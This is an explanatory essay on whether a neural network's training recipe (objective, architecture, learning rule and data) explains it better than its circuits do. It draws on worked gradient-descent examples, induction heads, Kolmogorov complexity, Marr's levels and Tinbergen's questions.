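# Objectives, architectures and learning rules as explanations of trained neural networks

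## How a network is trained, and two ways to explain the result

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers write a training procedure and run it on examples, and the procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the program does its task well, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Scientists who want to know why such a model behaves as it does are studying something that people built but did not design in detail. For example, nobody wrote down the steps it uses to translate a sentence.

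Scientists can examine a trained network to work out what its parts do. They can also explain its properties by what engineers trained it to do, how they arranged its parts, and how each training example changed its numbers. In 2019 a group of neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers, including Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, proposed explaining the brain in this second way because it had worked so well for artificial networks. Judging their proposal requires some knowledge of how training works.

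### Weights, activations and the loss

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. The most popular function, according to the review *Deep learning for computational biology*, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2 has a sum of −0.5, so its activation is 0. If the second weight were −1, the activation would be 0.5.

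A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next and hold whatever the network has learned. Its activations are computed afresh for each input. Researchers use "representation" to mean the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something, such as a face or a word.

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. One step of it can be shown with a network that has one unit and one weight, and whose output is the weight times the input. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 3. The network outputs 1, which is too low by 2, so the squared-error loss is 4.

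The gradient is the slope of the loss: how steeply the loss would rise if the weight grew. Here it equals 2 × (output − correct output) × input, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent then applies this rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls from 4 to 1.44. Further steps bring the weight towards 1.5, where the output is exactly right. A step size of 0.3 would have overshot, moving the weight to 2.9 and raising the loss to 7.84.

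In a real network the same rule changes all the weights at once, and the gradient is a list with one slope for each weight. Computing these slopes is the hard part, because a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how each connection should change so that the whole system improves. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks by starting at the loss and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer, to compute every slope. Training starts from random weights. The program then repeatedly draws a batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

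### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then becomes a vector, a list that can contain several thousand numbers.

Every layer of the model then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of language models. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its additive form is one reason researchers can ask what any single component contributed.

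Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. A head uses its weights to turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position up to and including that one, which gives one score per position. A formula called softmax then converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. If there are only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the current position receives a blend of the two values in those proportions. The learned weights determine which pairs of positions score highly, so one head may link a verb to its subject while another links each token to the one before it.

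The other component, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It is a small, ordinary network that takes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed function, and takes weighted sums of the results. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions, while the perceptrons often transform it or retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector at the current position and that token's learned vector. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. No one has to label the training text, because it already contains the correct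 next token for nearly every position.

Engineers call this first and longest stage pre-training. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) pre-trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) on up to 200 billion tokens of web text. These models are small by commercial standards. After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Post-training makes it more reliable, and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers keep the next-token loss but replace the web pages with sample requests and good answers to them.

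The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model now produces whole answers, each answer gets a score, or reward, and the weight updates make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores commonly come from a second network that engineers have trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. For mathematics or programming, software can often check and score the answer directly. A modern assistant has therefore been trained on several objectives in sequence, with each stage starting from the weights the previous stage produced.

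### What designers specify

Richards and colleagues group the choices behind a network into three components:

- The *objective function*, or loss, measures how well the network does at its task. Learning raises or lowers this quantity.
- The *architecture* is the arrangement of units and connections. It fixes how information flows and which computations the network can or cannot learn.
- The *learning rule* is the procedure that changes the weights.

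For a transformer in pre-training, the objective is the next-token loss, the architecture is the stack of attention heads and perceptrons, and the learning rule is gradient descent. Together they make up the training recipe. The training data are also important, but separate from the recipe. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a fourth ingredient beside architecture, task and learning rule. It also includes the random starting weights and settings such as the step size in the learning rule, which is sensible because the small example above shows how much difference a setting can make.

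The list doesn't describe the computations the trained network will perform. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the transformer learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves. The researchers understood this only afterwards. The specification is also much smaller than the trained network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result has millions of weights.

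Specifying how a network learns is not entirely separate from specifying what it computes, though. An architecture rules out some computations and makes others easy, and engineers can build a particular computation into it. Godey and Artzi did this with copying. They gave their models an extra output component that points at an earlier position in the text and proposes the token found there. They did not specify when to copy or from where, which the models learned through training on the ordinary next-token loss.

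### One behaviour, two explanations

Suppose a story introduces a doctor named Ilse Quarrendon, and a page later the text reads "Ilse". A language model will give a high probability to "Quarrendon" as the next word. The online tutorial *Induction heads* uses the same kind of example. The model cannot have memorised the name, because it is invented and occurs nowhere in the training data. Why does the model predict it correctly?

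One answer is a circuit explanation, which describes how particular parts of the finished network produce the behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations in artificial networks, using the notions of features and circuits. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both indicates that some concept is present and affects what the model does about it. Features rarely match single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for directions, which are particular combinations of activations across many units. A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections between them, that jointly produce a behaviour.

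The circuit for the repeated name consists of two attention heads in different layers, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes. The first head marks each token with the token before it. The second uses those marks to find what followed "Ilse" last time and raise its probability. The circuit may be more elaborate when a name spans several tokens, as a rare surname usually does. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) presents evidence for a second set of heads, working in parallel, that copies whole words and names. Both explanations are claims about parts of the network, so researchers test them by switching off the heads in question and seeing whether the copying stops.

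A recipe explanation instead accounts for the network's properties as the result of its training recipe and data. In this case it starts with repetition in the texts. Godey and Artzi found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular pre-training collection had already appeared within the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. A model that can reuse what followed a word last time will predict such text better, so its loss will be lower. The architecture makes the reuse possible, because attention gives every position access to earlier ones, and gradient descent strengthens whatever weights lower the loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that ordinary attention heads acquire this copying mechanism during standard training.

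Researchers test this claim differently, by changing the training and seeing what forms in the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on text in pieces of different lengths. When the pieces were 16 tokens long or shorter, and so contained few repetitions, the copying heads did not form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) describe the difference between the two approaches in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Interpretability research had mostly established that a given circuit exists, and they wanted to show that a given distribution of data had caused it to form.

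Each answer supplies something the other leaves out. A researcher who knows only about the two heads cannot tell whether a model trained on other data or built to another design will have them too. From the recipe alone, a researcher can expect some kind of copying but could not find it in the network or remove it.

Richards and colleagues proposed the recipe explanation with the brain in mind, and it is unclear whether it suits transformers better. Nobody wrote the brain's objective or its learning rule, so neuroscientists have to infer both. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient while a transformer trains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that they can repeat and manipulate the training history, which no one can do with a brain. But Simon and colleagues also hold that the real obstacle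 is complexity, which complete records do not remove.

The other open question is whether the two kinds of explanation are rivals. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote as if neuroscientists had to choose, and should ask how the brain learns to work "instead of" how it works. Seven years later, Simon and colleagues expect the study of training and the study of circuits to support each other, much as physics and biology do. If they are right, a scientist can accept most of what Lillicrap and Kording said about recipes and still have good reason to look for the two heads that copy "Quarrendon".

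## The argument that the recipe is easier to understand than the result

Lillicrap and Kording teach deep learning, and they report that their students come away understanding the code that trains a network. The finished network is another matter. Anyone can read off all its weights, but nobody the two authors know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They built an argument on this contrast about what scientists should study, and Richards and colleagues made a similar one in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, their 2019 proposal about the brain. In outline:

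1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it, one short enough to grasp and to pass on.
2. The trained weights of a capable network have no compact description, because most of what they store came from the world, and the world has none.
3. The training recipe does have a compact description.
4. Scientists should therefore try to understand the recipe, and how it turns experience into a working system, before they try to understand the result.

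Both papers limit their claims. Richards and colleagues want a compact account of how the brain's responses emerge, not a compact model that predicts what each cell does for each input. They also do not ask neuroscientists to abandon bottom-up work, which starts from recordings of cells and circuits. Lillicrap and Kording are more pessimistic about understanding finished networks, but they recommend studying the recipe instead only "for the moment". They allow that someone may eventually understand a network trained to recognise photographs. Perhaps only a future superhuman intelligence will manage it, or perhaps someone will prove the task impossible. They also allow that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks if brains are more modular.

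### Board games, balloons and the genome

Compactness is easiest to see in games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of importance will never lose. No such short list of rules is known for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that even the reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, number about 10<sup>1600</sup>, so knowledge that halves the possibilities is almost useless. The rules of good play are also heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any short list of them, the remaining rules could still improve their play a lot. People have long tried to condense good play into instructional books, without much success.

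Their other example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, and presumably nobody is born knowing them. People recognise roughly 30,000 object categories and know similar facts about each. A system with human-like knowledge must therefore store a great many unrelated facts, and most of its information comes from outside the system.

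The recipe is short compared with the result, and people keep finding shorter ways to write it. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a script by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a small transformer in about 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. In the opening comment, Karpathy calls the file the complete algorithm and everything else "just efficiency".

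For brains, the counterpart of the code is whatever an animal inherits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it can supply at most 6 billion bits. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list them and has to contain rules for growing and adjusting them. Lillicrap and Kording expect the figure to be much lower than 6 billion bits, because the genome is highly redundant and most of its 20,000 or so genes probably carry no information specific to brains. They admit that nobody knows how much the non-coding DNA contributes.

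This limit shows that the brain has to learn a lot, but its recipe could still be long. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, or several hundred long books, which is more than anyone could hold in mind. The genome also needs a cell to read it, much as the 200 lines of Python need a computer to run them, and the cell's own machinery is complex. So the claim that brains have a short recipe depends on biologists finding one inside the 750 megabytes.

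### Why not do what physicists do with a gas?

Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for physicists to predict and control its behavior, even though nobody could list the position and speed of every atom in it. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar mid-level description of the brain, simpler than a list of cells but still accurate.

Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy. Averaging over the atoms in a gas loses little that a physicist needs, because the atoms are interchangeable and each has a short memory. Brain cells may each be unique, and their memory effectively goes back to the animal's birth, so averaging over them may discard what the animal has learned. They also think that a mid-level model cannot be compact and still do what a brain does in complicated domains. To match a person's knowledge of balloons, for example, it would have to contain the facts about balloons.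 They do expect good models in simple domains, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

Six years later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) drew a different conclusion from nearly the same premise. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and the essay argues that nobody is likely to distil the model's behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, engineers would presumably not have needed such a large model. But the essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. This is close to the gas physicist's approach, so even a reader who grants that the weights are hopelessly long has an alternative to the recipe. The recipe is preferable only if the objection to mid-level descriptions holds, and that objection is about whether such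 a description could do the brain's job, not whether it could help someone understand the brain.

### How long the recipe is with the data included

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard exact definition of description length, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A file of a million ones has a tiny K, because a one-line program prints it. A file of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the file can print it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount.

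Training is a program too. It takes in the data and a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and every later random choice, and it outputs the weights. Anyone who has the code, the data and the seed can run the program and get the weights, so those three things together are one description of the weights. The shortest description cannot be longer than that:

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

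The constant c covers the few instructions that join the pieces together. This is a case of a general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which means that running a short program on a file cannot add much to the file's complexity.

In practice, people who rerun the same training code usually get slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed these differences by fixing the order of every sum and the source of every random number. Their model is a transformer with 1.61 billion parameters, and anyone can replay a step of its training and get the same bits. Its weights really are a function of code, data and seed, and the published figures allow a comparison of sizes:

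| Ingredient | Calculation | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | the number 42 | 6 bits |
| Code | a deliberately high guess of a million lines, 40 characters each | 40 megabytes |
| Training text, stored plainly | 400 billion tokens × 17 bits | 850 gigabytes |
| Training text, compressed | 400 billion tokens × 3.7 bits | 186 gigabytes |
| Finished weights | 1.61 billion × 16 bits | 3.2 gigabytes |

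An uncompressed token takes 17 bits because the vocabulary has 128,256 entries. The compressed figure is for a program that uses the finished model's predictions to shorten the text. The model's loss on unseen text is 2.58 nats per token, which is 3.7 bits after dividing by 0.693. A better compressor might shorten the text further, so this is an upper limit on K(data).

Even so, the compressed text is nearly 60 times the size of the weights, so the code, data and seed together are a far longer description of the weights than the weight file itself. The recipe looks short because Lillicrap and Kording openly leave out the data. They point out that research papers print the architecture, the loss and the learning rule but only refer to the data, because nobody would grasp a million labelled images by having them read aloud.

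Their claim survives in a conditional form. Let K(weights | data) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights when it receives the data as input. Then

K(weights | data) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + c

The recipe for OPEN-1B is compact in the sense that someone who already has the training text needs at most about 40 megabytes more, about 1 per cent of the size of the weight file, to determine the value of every weight.

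Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a way of sending a network that depends on the same fact. Sender and receiver share the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rule and a set of unlabelled images. The sender transmits only the labels, one block at a time, and uses the current network's predictions to shorten the message. After each block, the receiver trains on it exactly as the sender did, so both always have the same network. At the end the receiver has the labels and the finished weights, although the sender never transmitted the weights. Sending the labels this way takes more bits than encoding them with the finished network's predictions would. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this excess is on average an upper limit on the description length of the weights. The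 excess can be much smaller than the data, since a network need not retain all the information in its training data.

Something shorter might therefore be able to replace the data in an explanation. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists must include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in their account of vision, or whether a set of statistics would be enough. One statistic, that about 60 per cent of tokens repeat something earlier in the text, explains much of the copying of "Quarrendon", but no similar figure would explain what a model has learned about balloons.

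### Are the weights incompressible?

Most files have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than files. A randomly chosen file has less than a one in a thousand chance of being shortened by even 10 bits. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, extends this counting argument to programs. Seiller calls an algorithm succinct if its size is a vanishing fraction of the size of the program that implements it, and shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm falls towards zero as programs get longer. A neural network with arbitrary weights is therefore unlikely to have a succinct algorithm.

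The weights that training produces are not arbitrary, though. The transformer that learned clock arithmetic has many weights, but its method can be described in a few lines of mathematics. As *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains, a network that implements a simple pattern should have low complexity however many parameters it has, while one that has memorised random labels must have high complexity. The counting argument cannot show which of these kinds of network a language model resembles more.

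Measurements of how much models memorise give some support to the view that their weights are full of arbitrary facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts, and another that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. Storage for facts seems to grow in proportion to the network's size, as one would expect if the facts do not reduce to anything simpler.

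Trained weights can be compressed a great deal, so "incompressible" is too strong a word for them, but they remain far too long for a person to read. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of OPEN-1B could hold 5.8 billion bits, almost the same as the limit for the human genome. The weight file uses 16 bits per parameter, more than four times as many, so much of it may be redundant. The 2020 review of visual networks mentions a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent, but 5 per cent of OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion weights is still 80 million. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read.

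Go is an awkward example for the two authors because it gave the network no complicated world to store. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game without any human data, from the rules and a learning algorithm that had it play against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting network is large and plays at a superhuman level. By the inequality above, its weights have a very low K.

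AlphaZero's weights have no short description that a player could use. K ignores computing time, so it rates a program that needs months of training as highly as one that answers at once. Finzi and colleagues consider this a defect when the observer has limited computing power, and they propose a measure that counts only the structure such an observer can extract. Lillicrap and Kording make nearly the same point when they write that no one knows a compact way to express the "instantaneous" value of a Go position. An exhaustive search from the rules would give the exact value in principle, but no one could ever finish it.

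Weights can be hard to describe because they store many unrelated facts, or because they store the results of a very long computation. A language model probably has both. Nobody can shorten a list of unrelated facts, but the results of a computation may have a shorter usable description that nobody has found yet. The wave method for clock arithmetic was once such an undiscovered description. Proving that no shorter description exists could be very hard. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand, and that no one can use the system to prove that a particular file's K is above it. A proof that weights are beyond human understanding would therefore have to rest on something other than K.

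### Whether understanding needs a short description

Ierusalem and Senin (2019) replied to the essay within months in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*. They argued that if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, engineers would still understand the code better. In their view, code is easy to understand because programmers know all its levels, from single instructions to the whole program, and can say how a mistake at one level will affect the others.

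The example shows that shortness is not enough, since a list of 1,000 weights is short but a reader learns very little from it. It is weaker evidence that shortness is unnecessary, because programmers don't keep 10,000 lines of code in mind at once. They rely on a brief summary of each part and can ignore the inside of one part while they work on another. A better premise would be that people need a compact description of whatever part or level they are looking at. Long systems can meet that condition if they divide cleanly into parts, which is presumably why Lillicrap and Kording mention modularity as something that could make brains tractable. How cleanly trained networks divide is an empirical question.

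A description could also be short because it leaves things out. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such lossy models may be interesting, but doubt that they work for complicated tasks, where more compressed systems tend to perform poorly. The AI Frontiers essay adds that compression loses the rare cases for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

Both objections assume that a description must perform well before it can provide understanding. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, gives reasons to doubt this. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple formula to decode intended arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. The formula assumed that each cell fires most for movement in one preferred direction, that its firing falls along a cosine curve as the movement turns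 away from that direction, and that the cells' preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe that both the cosine curve and the even spread are false assumptions. Later decoders predict movements better but are harder to understand. Chirimuuta argues that more accurate models can provide less understanding, and that idealised models which are not literally true may provide more.

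If that is right, the argument for the recipe is somewhat weaker. A rough and partly false account of a trained network could give real understanding even though no one could run it in place of the network. How useful the account is would depend on the purpose, since it would still be a poor basis for promising that the network will never do something dangerous.

### Growing a network and writing one

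In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares training a model to growing a tomato plant from seed. People can water the plant and keep the weeds down, but, he asks, "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" A gardener can follow a reliable recipe for growing tomatoes without knowing any botany. Ierusalem and Senin likewise say that understanding a neural network's code is not the same as understanding the network. By their severe standard, someone understands networks only if, when told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, they could answer that it should have 101.

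The philosopher Henk de Regt, whom Chirimuuta follows, sets a more moderate standard. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. By this standard, recipes give partial understanding. Anyone who has followed gradient descent through a small example can predict that an enormous step size will overshoot, but nobody predicted from the recipe that a transformer would use waves to do clock arithmetic.

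When Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, they had the code, the data and control over every random choice. At around 116 billion tokens, they still found the gradients slowly growing for no obvious reason. They traced the problem to a low-precision attention routine that was returning gradients of zero for the queries, while another parameter kept growing to compensate. They had not predicted this from their code, but they could find the fault and repair it by rescaling the gradients and removing the parameter. Someone with only the finished weights could have done neither. Lillicrap and Kording recommend recipes because of this kind of advantage. Someone who knows how a network was made can change the recipe and build variants for new problems, whereas the weights alone are useful for little beyond the task the network already performs.

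The two authors also describe what it would look like to understand the trained network itself. A good language for describing trained networks would let engineers write high-level code that directly constructs a strong image recogniser or Go player, with no training. They had no such language in 2019, and nobody has yet written a capable language model that way. This is a good test because an account of a circuit may sound convincing and still omit half of what matters, but a network built from that account would visibly perform badly.

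The test may be too hard, however, because it requires engineers to supply everything the network knows as well as the way it works. Suppose someone wrote a short program that copies repeated names, looks up facts and combines them into sentences, and then filled a large table of facts for it from an encyclopaedia. Most people would say the programmer understood the system, even without having read the table. Lillicrap and Kording already make this kind of division for the recipe, which they count as compact after setting aside hundreds of gigabytes of data. By the same standard, a description of a trained network should count as compact if its procedures are short and only its stored facts are long.

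## What kind of explanation a training recipe gives

A short description can still answer the wrong question. For example, naming the two attention heads that copy "Quarrendon" does not explain why language models copy names at all.

Cognitive scientists sort questions about a system by explanatory level, which is a way of describing the system that answers one kind of question and ignores details that only other questions need. The questions that matter most here are what a system computes, how it computes this, and why it came to work that way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question, but the three questions are easy to confuse because someone who asks "Why did the model write Quarrendon?" could mean any of them.

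### Marr's three levels

The best-known set of levels comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, and his later book *Vision* (1982) has three. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a supermarket cash register:

- At the *computational* level, the register adds prices.
- At the *algorithmic* level, it represents the prices in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows certain steps, such as adding the last digits first and carrying.
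- At the *implementational* level, cogs or silicon circuits carry out those steps.

A theory at Marr's computational level has to state what a system computes and show why that computation suits the task. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think philosophers have neglected the second requirement. For example, addition suits a cash register because a free item should leave the bill unchanged, whereas if the register multiplied prices, one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

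This reason doesn't explain where the register came from. Its maker may have thought hard about shopping or copied a rival's machine, and addition would suit the shop equally well either way. Marr's "why" is therefore a different question from why the system came to be as it is, which none of his levels addresses.

A training recipe fits this scheme only in part. The objective belongs near the computational level, since the next-token loss defines what counts as a good output. But the objective does not determine which function the trained network computes, because many functions can have a similar loss. The architecture limits which algorithms are available. The learning rule and the training data have no place in the scheme.

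Marr wrote, "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons." Stereopsis is the perception of depth with two eyes. Lillicrap and Kording, who advocate training recipes as explanations, would agree, but they propose a theory of the learning process instead of Marr's mathematical theory of the task.

Researchers disagree about which level of analysis circuit explanations belong to. He et al. count most research of this kind as implementational. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, which engineers already understand, and want mechanistic interpretability to supply the algorithm. By their standard, an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. A recipe explanation has no such steps, so this test doesn't apply to it.

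### Learning as a further level

Tomaso Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, later called their omission of learning surprising. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) added a level for learning and development above the computational one, and a level for evolution above that. His reason was that someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will end up using. He also suggested that a description of the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions might be "deeper and more useful" than the details of what is learned. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument seven years later, although in 2012 Poggio thought that deep networks were probably a distraction.

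Poggio printed two objections from colleagues. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone could give a complete description of a complex system at the level of "learning". Keith Nishihara thought it more useful to treat learning as a separate subject with its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms.

Nishihara's version suits neural networks better. A training program computes weights with a low loss, uses gradient descent with backpropagation as its algorithm, and runs on particular hardware and software. The low-precision attention routine that disturbed the training of OPEN-1B was a fault in the implementation of training, and a description of the finished model's algorithm would not mention it. Marr's levels also all describe the same thing: the turning of the cogs does not cause the addition, because it is how the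 register adds. A training run, however, is separate from the finished network and causes it. A recipe explanation is therefore a causal account of where a network came from, and supplements Marr's levels rather than adding a higher one.

Poggio held that full understanding requires every level. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), including Richards and Kording, take a similar view in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They want a model of a brain function to specify the computation and show how it arises from learning, development and natural selection.

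Biologists have long made a comparable division. In 1961 Ernst Mayr separated immediate causes, which operate during an animal's life, from evolutionary ones. A robin sings in spring because longer days change its hormones, and also because robins that sang left more offspring. Two years later Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions, which He and colleagues think AI researchers may find useful. He asked how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. Applied to the copied surname, the two schemes line up like this:

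| Question | Answer | Marr's level | Tinbergen's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model compute? | A higher probability for whatever followed "Ilse" before | Computational | None |
| Why does that suit the task? | Texts repeat themselves, so copying lowers the loss | Computational | Survival value |
| How does the model compute it? | Two attention heads in different layers | Algorithmic and implementational | Mechanism |
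| Why did it come to work this way? | Gradient descent strengthened the weights that lowered the loss | None | Development and evolution |

Training resembles both development and evolution. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the computer scientist Daniel Yamins compare the objective to evolutionary fitness, the architecture to anatomy, and the learning rule to evolution and lifetime learning together. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they add that searching for a good architecture is somewhat like evolution, while adjusting the weights is more like learning. On that view, the evolutionary explanation of a transformer includes the history of the designs that engineers tried and dropped.

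### Optimal, or merely where training led

A training recipe can support two kinds of explanation. According to a normative explanation, the network has its properties because they are the best way to meet the objective. In a historical explanation, it has them because this training run, with these starting weights and data, produced them.

Neuroscientists have used normative explanations for decades. Cao and Yamins describe a 1996 model by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, a one-layer network optimised to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. Although nobody had built edge detection into the network, its units came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. This suggests that V1 responds to edges because doing so is an efficient way to encode what animals see.

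Such an explanation needs the right objective. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) point out in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* that neuroscientists usually have to guess what a circuit is for before they can compare it with an ideal one. They propose inferring the objective from recordings instead, but their method assumes that the cells' responses are already optimised for something.

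Knowing the objective is still not enough if training stops early. Recall the network with one weight, which started at 0.5 and whose best value was 1.5. With a step size of 0.05, each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance, so after t steps

weight = 1.5 − 0.6<sup>t</sup> × (1.5 − starting weight)

After one step the weight is 0.9. Only the weight's history explains this value, because nothing about the objective makes 0.9 special. After ten steps the weight is 1.494, and starting at 3.5 would have given 1.512. By then the starting point hardly matters, so it is nearly sufficient to give the normative explanation that the weight is about 1.5 because 1.5 gives the lowest loss.

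Training history can affect the final weights even when training reaches the optimum. Suppose the network has two weights, and its output is their sum times the input. Any two weights that add up to 1.5 are now equally good. Both weights have the same gradient, so every step changes them by the same amount. If they start at 0.5 and 0, they end at 1.0 and 0.5, and if they start at 0 and 0.5, they end at 0.5 and 1.0. The objective explains why the weights add up to 1.5 but not their individual values, which depend on the training history.

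Grokking is a more realistic case. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. For a long time the network seemed only to have memorised its training examples, but then it abruptly began to get unseen examples right. If the researcher had stopped the run on time, the network would only have memorised its examples, and it would have been wrong to explain it as the best solution to the task.

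Engineers generally stop pre-training a language model when they have used up the planned data and computing, whether or not the loss is still falling, so a normative explanation can at most identify what training was pushing towards. Cao and Yamins accept the general point, since they distinguish a system that some process has optimised from one that is optimal. They hope that a good model of the brain will fall short in the same ways as the brain. They also write that if a structure is an accident of history, there is in a sense no "why" to find. That may be true in practice for a brain, whose history is mostly lost, but an accident during a recorded training run has a cause that researchers can look for.

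### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

A normative explanation is most informative if a task has only one good solution, or several that are much alike. Cao and Yamins argue that this becomes more likely as tasks get harder. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B, which means at least as many systems can do B as can do A. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle because the number of solutions falls as difficulty rises.

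Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. It is not enough by itself to infer a mechanism from a task, because even a small set of solutions can be varied. For that inference, they also need the claim that the few remaining solutions resemble one another in the ways that matter for the task.

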